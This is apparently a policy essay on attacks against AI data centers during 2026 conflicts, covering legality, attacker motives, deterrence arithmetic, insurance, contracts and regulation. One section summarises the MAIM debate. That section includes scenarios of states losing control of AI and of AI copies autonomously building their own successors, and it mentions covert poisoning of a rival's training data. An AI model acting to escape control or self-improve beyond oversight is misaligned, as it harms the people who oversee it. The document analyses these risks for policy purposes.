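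An attack on a lawful target must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property count as harm. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data and days without payments count, but an attacker who can foresee that an outage will kill hospital patients has a strong reason to count those deaths.

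Both sides must also take feasible precautions. The attacker must check what the site does and choose the weapon and timing that limit civilian harm. The state that controls the site must protect civilians from the effects of an attack. UNIDIR leaves open whether this duty requires separate buildings for military and civilian computing. Separate buildings would make bank customers safer but would also make the military one easier for an enemy to find.

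UNIDIR takes the firmer position that the military advantage of destroying a data center must be judged without regard to whether another site can take over, so an operator can't make a site unlawful to attack by arranging backups. Its article gives no argument for this, and the phrase "in the circumstances ruling at the time" seems to count against it, because an attacker who knows that the military's work will continue elsewhere within minutes gains little from the strike. But attackers rarely know what backups exist, and several strikes together may exhaust them.

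If UNIDIR is right, backups for banks and hospitals make an attack easier to justify as proportionate because they reduce the expected harm to civilians, but backups for the army don't reduce the advantage that the attacker may claim. An operator who prepares well for both would therefore make the building easier to attack lawfully.

Opinions differ on whether the 2026 strikes were lawful, partly because little is public about what the data centers were used for. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, thinks such strikes probably break the law. The Iranian news agency Mehr accepts that military importance alone doesn't justify attacking every data center, but says Iran's strikes were lawful because the sites supported US operations. UNIDIR found no public evidence that the sites supported those operations.

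UNIDIR raises two further problems for companies that sell computing to armed forces. Civilian technicians lose their legal protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it is unsettled whether running a dual-use data center counts as taking part. A cloud can also spread military work across neutral countries, which could tempt an enemy to attack far from the war.

### Making money

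Criminals usually want something they can sell or use, so credentials, gateways and software packages are better targets for them than power or cooling systems. The LiteLLM attackers collected keys, and the ShadowRay attackers used other people's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Neither group needed an outage, and a miner earns nothing when the machines stop. Someone who sells access to a stolen model account also needs the account to keep working.

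An attacker can also demand a ransom, which the victim may pay to end an outage. *Dateline Ashburn* (Marx, 2025) describes a 2019 ransomware attack on CyrusOne's New York data center that affected six of its customers. A victim who can restore everything from backups within hours has little reason to pay. An AI company might be more afraid of a thief who threatened to publish its weights or its users' conversations, which backups couldn't prevent.

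Cost deters criminals less than armies. Marx cites a 2021 count by the security firm Phobos Group of more than 98,000 exposed industrial control systems, including some that data centers used. Criminals worry more about police and government attention than about cost. In 2021, ransomware from the gang DarkSide led to a shutdown of the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast. Within days, the gang said it had lost its servers and some of its money and was closing.

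### Slowing a rival's AI program

A short outage does little to slow a rival's AI program, because engineers can restart training from a checkpoint. Three days without power delay a 100-day training run by about 3%. If the company loses a fifth of its accelerators and can't replace them, the same run takes 125 days. Attacks on chips therefore serve this aim best. An attack on the factories that make them would slow a rival even more over time, but it would also hurt the attacker if its own companies buy from the same factories.

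Covert tampering could be cheaper than destroying chips. If an intruder corrupted a rival's training data, the rival might spend months producing a poor model without knowing why. An article in Small Wars Journal notes that such damage can look like an ordinary engineering problem. The attacker has little reason to fear retaliation as long as the victim can't tell who did it, or that anyone did. The article bases this on academic research and on attacks against power grids, and it describes no such attack on a working AI program.

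The Yandex strikes are the closest real case, although Zelensky did not mention AI when he explained the first one. Bendett expected them to set Russian AI back significantly. Yandex later said its supercomputers had survived, and Mint's *Decoded* calls the long-term effect uncertain.

### The proposal to sabotage a bid for AI dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain dominance through AI. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

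One argument is that rivals have a reason to sabotage a state's AI project before it succeeds. A state with far more capable AI than anyone else might be able to disarm them, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals also have the means, because large data centers are hard to hide and easier to damage than to protect. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance.

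Rivals would start the sabotage by spying, then use insiders and hackers to secretly degrade the training. If this failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and finally strike the data centers physically. To reduce the risk of war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centers away from cities, and allow inspections.

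Many of the objections concern what rivals can see. A breakthrough inside an AI company may be less obvious than a missile launch. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the moment when AI begins to improve itself rapidly is too late and too unclear to serve as the trigger. He wants earlier limits that rivals can check.

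Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a hidden AI project would need enormous data centers and many employees, so foreign intelligence agencies would probably learn about it, and that deterrence can work without certainty or perfectly clear limits. This addresses the worry about missing hidden projects better than the worry about mistaking harmless projects for dangerous ones. A satellite can find a gigawatt data center, but it can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users.

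Another objection is that sabotage could start a war and still fail to stop a large program. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND, raises such doubts. In 2026 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit data centers in nuclear-armed Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But the two countries had been at war for years, so this is weak evidence of what China or the United States would do if the other attacked in peacetime. And if Yandex's supercomputers did survive, even three successful strikes delayed their work without destroying the most valuable equipment.

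Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that inspections would let states spare data centers that only serve consumers. Covert tampering with training code or data could leave existing services running. But an attack on power or cooling would stop everything in the building, including any model serving done alongside training.

Some model serving may be an attacker's main target. In the scenario that worries Hendrycks and his co-authors most, many copies of an AI do AI research around the clock and build their own successors. Running those copies is inference, so a rival who stopped only the training runs would not stop the research.

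Users could lose service even if an attack hit only a training site, because the company could shift its remaining machines from serving customers to research. A company that uses 27% of its computing to serve customers, about the most that Anthropic uses, could lose a quarter of its total computing and still keep research at full strength by taking the whole loss from the customers' share. A company in a race for dominance might well do that.

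## Whether resilience deters attacks

Backups limit the harm an attack does. They may also deter some attacks, because an attacker who expects to achieve little may not try. Whether this happens depends on what attackers want and what they believe about the target, so it is much harder to establish than whether a backup works.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by convincing them that they would probably lose more than they would gain. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of doing this. A defender can threaten to respond with unacceptable damage (deterrence by punishment) or convince the attacker that the attack will probably fail (deterrence by denial). Snyder was writing about the Cold War, when NATO could threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons or station enough troops in West Germany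 to make an invasion look hopeless.

Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, describes how Snyder compared nuclear retaliation with troops on the border. Retaliation would hurt an attacker far more, but the attacker is less likely to expect it because the defender would have to fear a nuclear counterattack. Troops who are already under attack will almost certainly fight back. An attacker can likewise expect a cloud to fail over, because software can start the failover within seconds without a president having to risk war.

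Snyder also separated deterrence, which acts on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's ability to do harm. Torsvoll (2017) explains in a review of Snyder's book that strengthening one doesn't necessarily strengthen the other. For example, a backup site that no attacker knows about can keep a service running, but it can't deter anyone.

Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, applied these ideas to computer networks in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). He counts resilience as part of denial, because attacks on a system that recovers quickly can "look futile". He thinks Japan would have judged more accurately what it stood to gain and lose by attacking Pearl Harbor if it had better understood how resilient the United States was.

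Nye adds two restraints that don't depend on the defender's weapons or backups. One is mutual dependence, which he calls entanglement. In 2009 China's army urged its government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would be expensive for China too, and the government sided with the bank. The other restraint is norms, since a government that breaks a widely shared rule may lose influence abroad.

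| Restraint | Why the attacker holds back | Must the victim know who attacked? | Weakness in protecting AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Fear of the response | Yes | The victim's government may not want to risk a war over a data center |
| Denial | The attack seems unlikely to achieve much | No | The attacker may want something other than an outage |
| Mutual dependence | The attack would also hurt the attacker | No | Iran and Russia make little use of American clouds |
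| Norms | Loss of reputation | To some degree | The US proposal that Nye describes protects civilian infrastructure only in peacetime |

### A simple rule for the attacker's choice

The rule below is an illustration and doesn't come from Snyder or Nye. An attacker goes ahead if

p[V(1 − R) + S] > C + qL

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is the value of a complete outage to the attacker, and R is the share of the service that the operator preserves. S is the value to the attacker of the attack's other effects, such as destroyed chips or a public show of strength. C is the cost of the attack, including the effects of mutual dependence and damage to the attacker's reputation, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss that retaliation would cause.

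Suppose that p = 0.6, V = 100 and the attacker's cost, C + qL, is 30. Suppose also that the attacker cares only about the outage, so S = 0. If the operator can preserve a fifth of the service (R = 0.2), the expected gain is 0.6 × 80 = 48, which exceeds the cost, so the attack is worthwhile. If the operator can preserve four fifths (R = 0.8), the expected gain falls to 0.6 × 20 = 12, which is less than the cost, so resilience deters the attack.

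Now suppose that destruction or publicity is worth another 40 to the attacker (S = 40). At R = 0.8 the gain is 0.6 × (20 + 40) = 36, and the attack goes ahead. The operator would have to preserve 90% of the service to bring the gain down to 30. If S were above 50, even a perfect backup would not deter the attack, because the attacker would gain more than 30 without interrupting the service.

Better physical protection, by contrast, lowers p and therefore both kinds of gain. In the example with S = 40 and R = 0.8, air defences that cut the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.5 would reduce the expected gain to 30.

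Yamashita describes an earlier formula by the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed if the attacker's costs multiplied by the chance of retaliation exceed the benefit multiplied by the chance of no retaliation. This assumes that retaliation takes away the benefit, which makes sense when an army has to give back conquered land. But retaliation doesn't restore a burnt-out data center, so the rule above lets the attacker keep the gain.

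All these numbers are invented, and different parts of a government would choose different ones. Nye points out that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different ideas of what risk is acceptable. The rule is mainly useful for showing which quantity an argument about deterrence depends on.

### Attackers who want destruction

An obvious objection to relying on resilience is that S may be large. The Strategist favours distributed systems, but it describes economic disruption, delay and a show of reach as "ends in themselves". An attacker who wants those things may be satisfied with a strike that the cloud survives.

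On September 16, the day after Amazon announced that it couldn't recover some customers' data, Iranian state media publicized the loss. Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026) presented it as a result of Iran's retaliation. This shows that lasting damage was useful to Iran as propaganda, but not that Iran launched the drones for that purpose, since governments usually publicize whatever their weapons achieve.

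The Gulf states' reputation is also at risk. EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán. Je hrozba reálná?* cites an analyst in Washington who told CNN that she expects attacks on Gulf data centers mainly to harm the local economies, their reputation as safe places to invest and their hopes of becoming centers of AI. Failover to Europe can keep a customer's chatbot running, but it doesn't make the customer more willing to build the next data center in Abu Dhabi.

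Operators can reply that good preparation also reduces S. A strike destroys fewer chips if they are spread over many sites, and no data is permanently lost if intact copies exist elsewhere. An outage that nobody notices is also a poor demonstration of strength. This reply is more convincing when the attacker wants lasting damage than when the attacker wants pictures of a burning building.

For thieves, S is the value of the stolen weights or conversations. Resilience may make theft a bigger problem because it means more copies to steal.

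### Attackers who strike more sites

If one strike isn't enough, an attacker can launch several. Suppose a service needs the capacity of three sites and runs on four equal ones. Losing one site has no effect, losing two cuts the service by a third, losing three cuts it by two thirds, and losing all four stops it. For simplicity, suppose also that every strike succeeds and that the attacker cares only about the outage, which is again worth 100. The last two columns show the attacker's net gain.

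| Sites struck | Value of the outage | Net gain if each strike costs 30 | Net gain if each strike costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −30 | −20 |
| 2 | 33 | −27 | −7 |
| 3 | 67 | −23 | 7 |
| 4 | 100 | −20 | 20 |

If each strike costs the attacker 30, the best choice is not to attack. At 20, a single strike is not worthwhile, but destroying all four sites is. In that case the spare site does not prevent an attack and might lead to a larger one. It still helps the defender because the attacker must hit four sites instead of three, which makes the campaign worthwhile only if each strike costs less than 25, rather than 33.

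The difficulty and risk of each strike may also change during the campaign. After the first strike, the defender can move air defences to the remaining sites and may retaliate more heavily against further strikes. But the attacker has also learned what works. Ukraine had drones that could reach Yandex's buildings, and it hit three of the buildings in four days.

Spare capacity better deters an attacker who has few weapons or can use a method only once. For example, a hacker who exploits a previously unknown software flaw reveals it, and the operator may fix it before a second attack.

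### Attackers who choose a weaker layer

Attackers can also change targets. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings became harder and terrorists turned more to kidnapping. An AI service has many alternative targets because the failure of any layer it depends on can stop it. If the model runs at ten sites but every user has to log in through the same system, an attacker can disrupt the service by targeting only the login system.

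*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses how a defender should divide scarce resources when the attacker chooses a target deliberately. It covers cases where protecting one site doesn't protect the others, and measures such as border defence or intelligence that protect all of them. It also covers threats that can arise by accident or on purpose, and defenders who don't know which target the attacker prefers.

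Suppose an attacker expects to gain 48 from hitting a data center, 40 from hitting its substation and 35 from hitting its login system, and each attack costs 30. The operator spends its whole budget on spare servers, which cuts the gain from hitting the data center to 12. The attacker can still gain 40 by switching to the substation, so the spending has reduced the attacker's best gain by only 8, and that gain still exceeds the cost of the attack.

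Lowering all three numbers to 30 instead would have taken reductions of 18, 10 and 5. The total of 33 is less than the operator spent on the data center alone, and none of the attacks would then be worth making. This assumes that each point of reduction costs the same in every layer, which is unlikely. The example still shows why an operator who wants to deter attacks should find out what the attacker would do next before adding a third copy of any component.

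The defender can still succeed when an attacker changes targets, because the next-best target is usually worth less to the attacker and may require other skills. For example, an army with long-range drones may not have anyone who can break into a login system. An attacker may also move on to a different company, which protects the first company but leaves the public at risk.

Powell's categories also help compare backups with guards. A fence around one data center protects only that site, and only from people. Air defences or shared warnings about stolen credentials may protect many sites at once. Spare capacity also helps after a storm or a bad software update, so it can be worth buying even if the operator badly misjudges the attacker.

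### What the attacker knows

Denial deters an attacker only if the attacker believes the operator can preserve its service. Suppose an operator can preserve 80% of its service but the attacker thinks it can preserve only 40%. With the earlier numbers and S = 0, the attacker expects to gain 0.6 × 60 = 36, which exceeds the cost of 30, so it attacks. It actually gains 0.2 × 60 = 12. Both sides are worse off than if the attacker had known the true figure.

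Iran's public statements suggest either such a misjudgement or a bluff. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported on November 30, 2026 that Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, had threatened to attack US-linked data centers in the Middle East if the United States struck Iran again. He said that this could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet". About six analysts who spoke to CNN disagreed, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*. They expected extensive and sustained attacks to seriously harm the region's economies, but not to cause a collapse in the United States. Jonathan Hjembo of TeleGeography said the global internet had no single point of failure.

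Rezaei was himself trying to deter the United States by threatening its companies' data centers, so he had a reason to exaggerate what he could do to them. Resilience in the Gulf would weaken that threat by leaving Iran with less to destroy, but only if Iran's leaders recognized it. The Iranian news agency Mehr dismisses the UAE's plan to spread out its AI campus because existing sites can't move.

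Operators could try to correct such beliefs by publishing how well they are prepared. But a badly prepared company would make the same claims, so an attacker has little reason to trust them. A company would be more convincing if it switched off a whole site in front of outside observers and its service kept running, but few will want to risk an outage for paying customers.

Openness can also reveal weaknesses. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) considers a defender who knows better than the attacker where the weak points are. Heavy spending on a weak site makes it safer, but the attacker may infer from the spending that the site was weak. A company that announces a large new investment in its login system may have the same problem. It would do better to publish how much of the service survived a test than to say where the backups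 are or what the engineers had to repair first.

### A declared threat of response

*Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, by Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, calls for deterrence by punishment. Harding wants the United States to declare that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country. She would not name the companies this covers, so that attackers have to worry about all of them and the government keeps its freedom to choose. She also wants the United States to respond with decisive force the first time the policy is tested. Her main argument is that cloud companies can move data but not buildings, and have no air defences of their own.

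A credible threat of this kind could deter attackers whom resilience can't. Suppose the cost of 30 in the example consists of C = 10 plus a 20% chance of retaliation that would cost the attacker 100. If the declaration raised that chance to 50%, the total would rise to 60, which is more than the 36 that even the attacker who values destruction at 40 would gain.

But the threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the retaliation would add to what the attacker already expects to suffer. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in March, the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran. If Iranian commanders expected the bombing to continue whatever they hit, sparing Amazon would have gained them nothing. EuroZprávy.cz reports that by late November Iran had also been under a US naval blockade for five months. Harding's policy would probably work better on a government that is still at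 peace and has more to lose.

It is also doubtful whether attackers would believe the threat. During the Cold War, Europeans asked whether an American president would risk New York to save Berlin. Nye observes that the Soviet Union never tried to seize West Berlin but did invade Afghanistan in 1979, where the United States had less at stake and less ability to respond. American troops in Berlin made the promise to defend the city more believable, because the Soviet Union could not have taken it without killing some of them. The Gulf states that Iran attacked also host American bases, but this did not protect the data centers.

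For the United States, defending a company's rented building in Bahrain seems more like defending Afghanistan than defending Berlin. If it promised decisive force and then did nothing after a small strike, its later threats would be less credible. If it kept the promise, it might start a war over damage that insurance could have covered.

Harding's deliberate vagueness may make an attacker cautious, but it may also tempt the attacker to find out where the limit is. Nye quotes the scholar Jon Lindsay, who argues that deterrence works where it is needed most and usually fails elsewhere, so attacks will continue on targets that are important but not the most important. Many data centers are in this category.

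After a hack, the United States might not know whom to punish. Nye recalls that many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, which US prosecutors later traced to a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Drone attacks are easier to attribute, so a declared threat of retaliation works better against physical attacks than covert ones.

Threats of punishment sometimes work. In the Second World War, fear of retaliation kept Hitler from using chemical weapons against Britain or the United States, while Japan used them against China. In 2015 China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed not to support commercial hacking after the United States threatened sanctions, though sceptics say some of the theft continued. These cases suggest that threats work best when they are clear and the other side can avoid punishment by changing its behaviour. The Strategist's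 *Deterrence in cyberspace* argues for combining defence with threats of punishment. A major military will get through most defences in time, but good defences and a threat of punishment together can still influence whether it decides to attack.

### The strikes of 2026

Neither backups nor retaliation stopped the attackers who struck repeatedly in 2026. Russia attacked another Ukrainian data center in December, almost two months after Ukraine retaliated against Yandex. Ukraine hit the unfinished Sberbank data center in October, within a week of the strikes on Yandex. That data center served nobody, so no backup could have made attacking it less attractive.

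Iran's claim to have attacked Amazon again in July, if true, also suggests that resilience may not deter attacks. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* reports that Iran said it had used cruise missiles. Amazon has not confirmed the attack. Most of its customers in Bahrain had moved out by April, when the region went offline, so a strike in July could have interrupted little. Even a false claim would suggest that Iran valued the publicity.

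However, the strikes are a poor test of whether strong resilience deters attacks, because many of the targets weren't very resilient. Amazon lost data that customers had kept in a single region, and the strikes on Yandex disrupted more than 80 services. A planner in Tehran or Kyiv who expected a serious outage was right. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Amazon's statement in September that "most customers" had restarted in other regions, but nobody could have known this before the first strike.

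The countries involved were also already at war. They had strong motives for revenge and had accepted much of the risk of retaliation. Their behaviour does not show that a criminal gang, or a government at peace, would ignore a good backup.

### Ukraine's data move in 2022

Ukraine's government used to keep its data on servers inside the country, as the law required. Parliament changed the law about a week before the Russian invasion in February 2022, and ministries then copied their data to commercial clouds abroad. Herzinger notes that important military software was moved there too. Harding, who visited Kyiv, reports that Ukraine uses cloud sites at home and abroad and thinks this has helped it fight.

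The move clearly worked as defence, because destroying a building in Kyiv would no longer destroy the only copy of the data. It is much less clear whether the move also worked as deterrence. Russia did not bomb the foreign data centers that held the copies, but several explanations fit this equally well. Russian planners may have thought there were too many copies to destroy. They may have feared a war with NATO, in which case the threat of punishment would have deterred them, not resilience. They may also have had no weapons to spare.

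Russia's behaviour inside Ukraine is just as hard to interpret. Its concentrated strikes on data centers began only in September 2026, more than four years after the move. The copies abroad may have made the buildings seem less worth attacking for a while. Or Russia may have preferred other targets, since it fired many missiles at power stations during those years, which also interrupts computing and does far more harm to civilians. In either case, the copies did not prevent the concentrated strikes on data centers in 2026.

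### Why deterred attacks leave no trace

A successful attack leaves damage that investigators can study, but when a planner considers an attack and drops the idea, the result looks the same as if nobody had considered one. Nye writes that attributing a particular decision to deterrence is always difficult and requires carefully reconstructing what would otherwise have happened.

He gives an example from 2016. President Obama reportedly warned President Putin in September against interfering in the US election, and the United States sent another warning eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow down, and the administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that the Russians had already achieved their main aims, which would also explain the slowdown.

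Comparing many cases doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Signorino and Tarar (2006) report that earlier statistical tests of deterrence are "highly problematic" because they used models that ignored how each side anticipates the other. A simple comparison of data centers with and without backups would have a similar problem. Suppose that 100 sites near a war all have good backups, and attackers hit 30 of them but would have hit 50 without the backups. The backups prevented 20 attacks. But if attackers hit only 2 of 100 sites without backups in peaceful countries, comparing the two groups would make backups seem to increase the risk of attack.

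Better evidence could come from comparing similar sites under similar threat, where some had backups for unrelated reasons and attackers knew which ones did. Captured planning documents could also help if they recorded why planners rejected a target. The known cases from 2022 and 2026 provide neither kind of evidence. They show that resilience doesn't deter every attacker, but not whether it has prevented any attacks or how many.

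According to the theory, resilience should work best at deterring criminals who want a ransom for ending an outage, since they gain nothing if the victim recovers on its own. It should work worst against a government at war that wants revenge and can reach many sites cheaply.

An operator can decide whether to buy backups without knowing whether they deter attacks. Torsvoll explains that Snyder judged military spending by its cost plus the expected loss, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage. If an operator has a 10% chance of being attacked in a given year, and an attack would cost it $1 billion, its expected loss is $100 million a year. Backups that reduce the damage by 60% would save $60 million a year even if they deterred nobody. If they also halved the chance of an attack, they would save another $20 million a year.

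## Who is responsible for protection and who bears the loss

An operator that weighs the cost of backups against its own expected loss leaves out what everyone else would lose. When drones hit Yandex's data centers, the pizza chain Dodo couldn't take orders on its website, in its app or even in its restaurants, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Supermarkets, a gym chain and an airport's website also had problems. An operator has little financial reason to prevent such losses unless a contract, a court or a regulator makes it pay for them.

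### Why companies buy too little protection

Suppose a provider has a 5% chance each year of a long outage that would cost it $200 million in refunds and lost business, and cost its customers and the public another $800 million. A backup that prevented the outage would cost $30 million a year. The backup would save the provider only $10 million a year on average, so the provider doesn't buy it. But it would save the provider, its customers and the public a combined $50 million a year on average, which is more than the backup costs.

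Customers could pay the provider to build the backup, but they can't easily check that the spare machines exist and are available. A shop whose card payments fail usually has no contract with the cloud provider behind the payment system. Providers may earn more after an attack. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that Amazon's shares rose after the March strikes, and that analysts expected customers to buy storage in more places. A provider that can sell a second copy as an extra has less reason to include one in the basic price.

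Companies that share systems have a further reason to spend too little on security, because an intruder can reach a careful company through a careless one. *Interdependent Security* (Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, 2003) models this problem. One example is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

The same model fits two AI companies, A and B, whose systems are connected. Each can spend an amount c to secure its own systems. A company that doesn't has a probability p of suffering a loss L through those systems, and it exposes the other company to the same loss with probability q. Each company can suffer the loss only once.

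Let L be $100 million, p 20%, q 10% and c $19 million. Company A's expected costs are then:

| | B protects itself | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A protects itself | c = $19 million | c + qL = $29 million |
| A doesn't | pL = $20 million | pL + (1 − p)qL = $28 million |

A and B each save $1 million by protecting themselves if the other does too, but lose $1 million by doing so if the other doesn't. Both companies may therefore stay unprotected and pay $28 million each, although they would pay only $19 million each if both protected themselves. If a large customer can persuade one of them to invest, the other will follow.

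Protection pays regardless of what the other company does only if

c < pL(1 − q)

which is $18 million here. If c is $22 million, neither company protects itself even when the other does, but both would still be better off if both did. Persuading one of them is no longer enough. A rule that binds both would work, and so would a fine of slightly more than $4 million for each company that doesn't comply.

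The model applies better to shared clusters and stolen credentials than to drone attacks. An attacker with drones can switch to an easier target, so companies may spend too much on making themselves less attractive targets than their neighbours.

### What contracts promise after an outage

Cloud contracts usually compensate customers with service credits, which are discounts on later bills. Amazon's published terms for rented virtual machines, for example, have offered a credit of 10% of the monthly fee if availability falls below 99.99%, 30% below 99%, and 100% below 95%. If a service is down for 14.5 hours in a 30-day month, its availability is 98%, so a customer who pays $100,000 a month would get a $30,000 credit, even if the outage cost it $2 million in sales.

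The terms also exclude events outside Amazon's reasonable control, and cloud contracts commonly limit other claims to the fees the customer paid in the past year. An AI company that rents its machines can recover only a small sum from its cloud provider, so it has good reason to put similar limits in its own contracts. Most of the loss then stays with the final customer, who knows least about the data centers.

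Amazon gave its Gulf customers credits after the strikes, and it may have given more than it owed if the strikes counted as an event outside its control. But credits only refund fees, so customers who lost their only copy of a database in Bahrain still bear that loss. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* puts Amazon's own loss at $150 million and says insurance won't cover it, but the figure is uncertain because it comes from a personal-finance site that repeats other reports.

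Yandex published a new user agreement on October 10, after the strikes on Sasovo and Kaluga and hours before the one on Vladimir. The agreement added a section on force majeure, the legal term for events beyond a party's control that excuse it from its obligations. The Insider reports that the section lists military action and terrorist attacks, including those with drones and missiles, as well as major power and communications failures with external causes. Yandex can announce such an event by posting a notice on its website within five working days.

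Yandex said it was only making the terms of its services consistent, and that the change did not alter existing legal rights. CNews overstates the clause's effect by describing it as a complete release from liability. In an earlier comment on similar clauses at online marketplaces, the lawyer Yuri Mirzoev wrote that force majeure doesn't excuse a company automatically. The company must show that it took reasonable precautions, and a court may treat ignoring a threat as poor preparation. The clause strengthens Yandex's defence but doesn't settle whether it is liable, because by October 10 it could hardly call drone attacks unforeseeable.

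Yandex's online marketplace, Yandex Market, had already gone further with its sellers in July. According to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Market Limits Liability for Drone Attacks After Wildberries Strikes* (2026), the old agreement excused both sides in such events, while the new one excuses only the marketplace. Yandex Market also dropped its promise to notify sellers immediately. Its competitor Ozon had excluded claims for drone damage on July 1, before the first strikes on Wildberries warehouses.

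### Insurance and the price of war

Ordinary property, cyber and business-interruption policies typically exclude war, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. Many Gulf businesses had earlier dropped separate war cover to save money. The Fairmont the Palm hotel in Dubai, which caught fire early in the war, was reportedly insured against terrorism and sabotage but not war.

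The legal label of an attack can therefore decide who pays. Russian investigators opened a terrorism case over the first two Yandex strikes, Kommersant reports, although Russia and Ukraine were at war. An insurer that covers terrorism but not war would have a strong reason to dispute that label. The same problem arises with hacking, as when the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers after the NotPetya malware wrecked its computers in 2017. Western governments attributed the malware to Russia's military, and the insurers called it an act of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, and the parties settled in 2024. In August 2022, while the case was still in the courts, Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies starting in March 2023.

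War cover in the Gulf became far more expensive after the strikes. Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon said in April that the annual price of $100 million of cover against war and terrorism had risen from $250,000 to $5 million, or from 0.25% to 5% of the insured value (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). An S&P analyst gave Hindustan Times a similar figure for real estate, 6% to 8%, compared with well under 1% in peacetime. Both estimates date from the early weeks of the war, and premiums may have changed since.

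Cover also became scarce. Peiser said developers could once buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single property but could now get only about $100 million. A developer could therefore insure only about a thirtieth of a $3 billion data center, whatever premium it offered. Insurers offer much more outside the war zone. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific describes a data-center insurance programme with up to $1 billion of terrorism cover and $400 million for cyber incidents and technology errors.

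Emily Harding of the think tank CSIS suggests that the US government could act as a backup insurer if private policies don't pay for acts of war. The government has shared insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks in the US since 2002. War in the Gulf has produced a closer precedent. *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026) describes a $40 billion US reinsurance facility, backed by Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway, that covers part of insurers' losses on shipping.

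Data centers can't move away from danger as ships can, so companies need to consider the risk before they build. An annual premium of 5% of the insured value covers an insurer's expected losses only if the chance of losing the whole building is at most one in twenty each year. Cheap public insurance would hide that risk from the next developer. A government could avoid this by charging premiums that rise with the danger and fall when the operator keeps tested copies elsewhere.

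### Critical-infrastructure rules in Britain

The UK has treated data centers as critical national infrastructure since September 2024. This status gives them priority for government help in a crisis but doesn't by itself impose security duties on their owners. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, would add those duties.

According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the UK bill would cover data centers with a computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own computing. One megawatt powers about eight racks of current accelerators, so almost any commercial AI site would be covered. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise these sites. Microsoft objects that a cloud company could face two sets of duties for the same building, because the UK already regulates cloud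 services.

A company would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would also have to notify customers who were probably harmed. The duty would cover incidents that don't interrupt service, which could include the theft of a model's weights.

The bill does not treat model serving as an essential service. It would cover the data centre and, in many cases, the cloud provider, but a company that only rents machines to run its chatbot may fall outside both categories. Regulators could still bring that company under the bill. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* describes a power to designate "critical suppliers" whose failure could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. The supplier of a model that many hospitals relied on might qualify.

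In October the British government added a clause about AI companies. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The government's stated priority is to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). That is a different aim from maintaining the AI services that hospitals use.

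The bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The House of Commons had considered the House of Lords' changes on November 24, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on December 7.

### Europe, Singapore and the United States

The EU's NIS2 directive imposes security and reporting duties in 18 sectors, as Brackett notes. The directive lists cloud companies, data centers, content delivery networks and DNS providers, but not AI model serving. A company that sells access to a model might count as a cloud provider, depending on how a regulator reads the definition.

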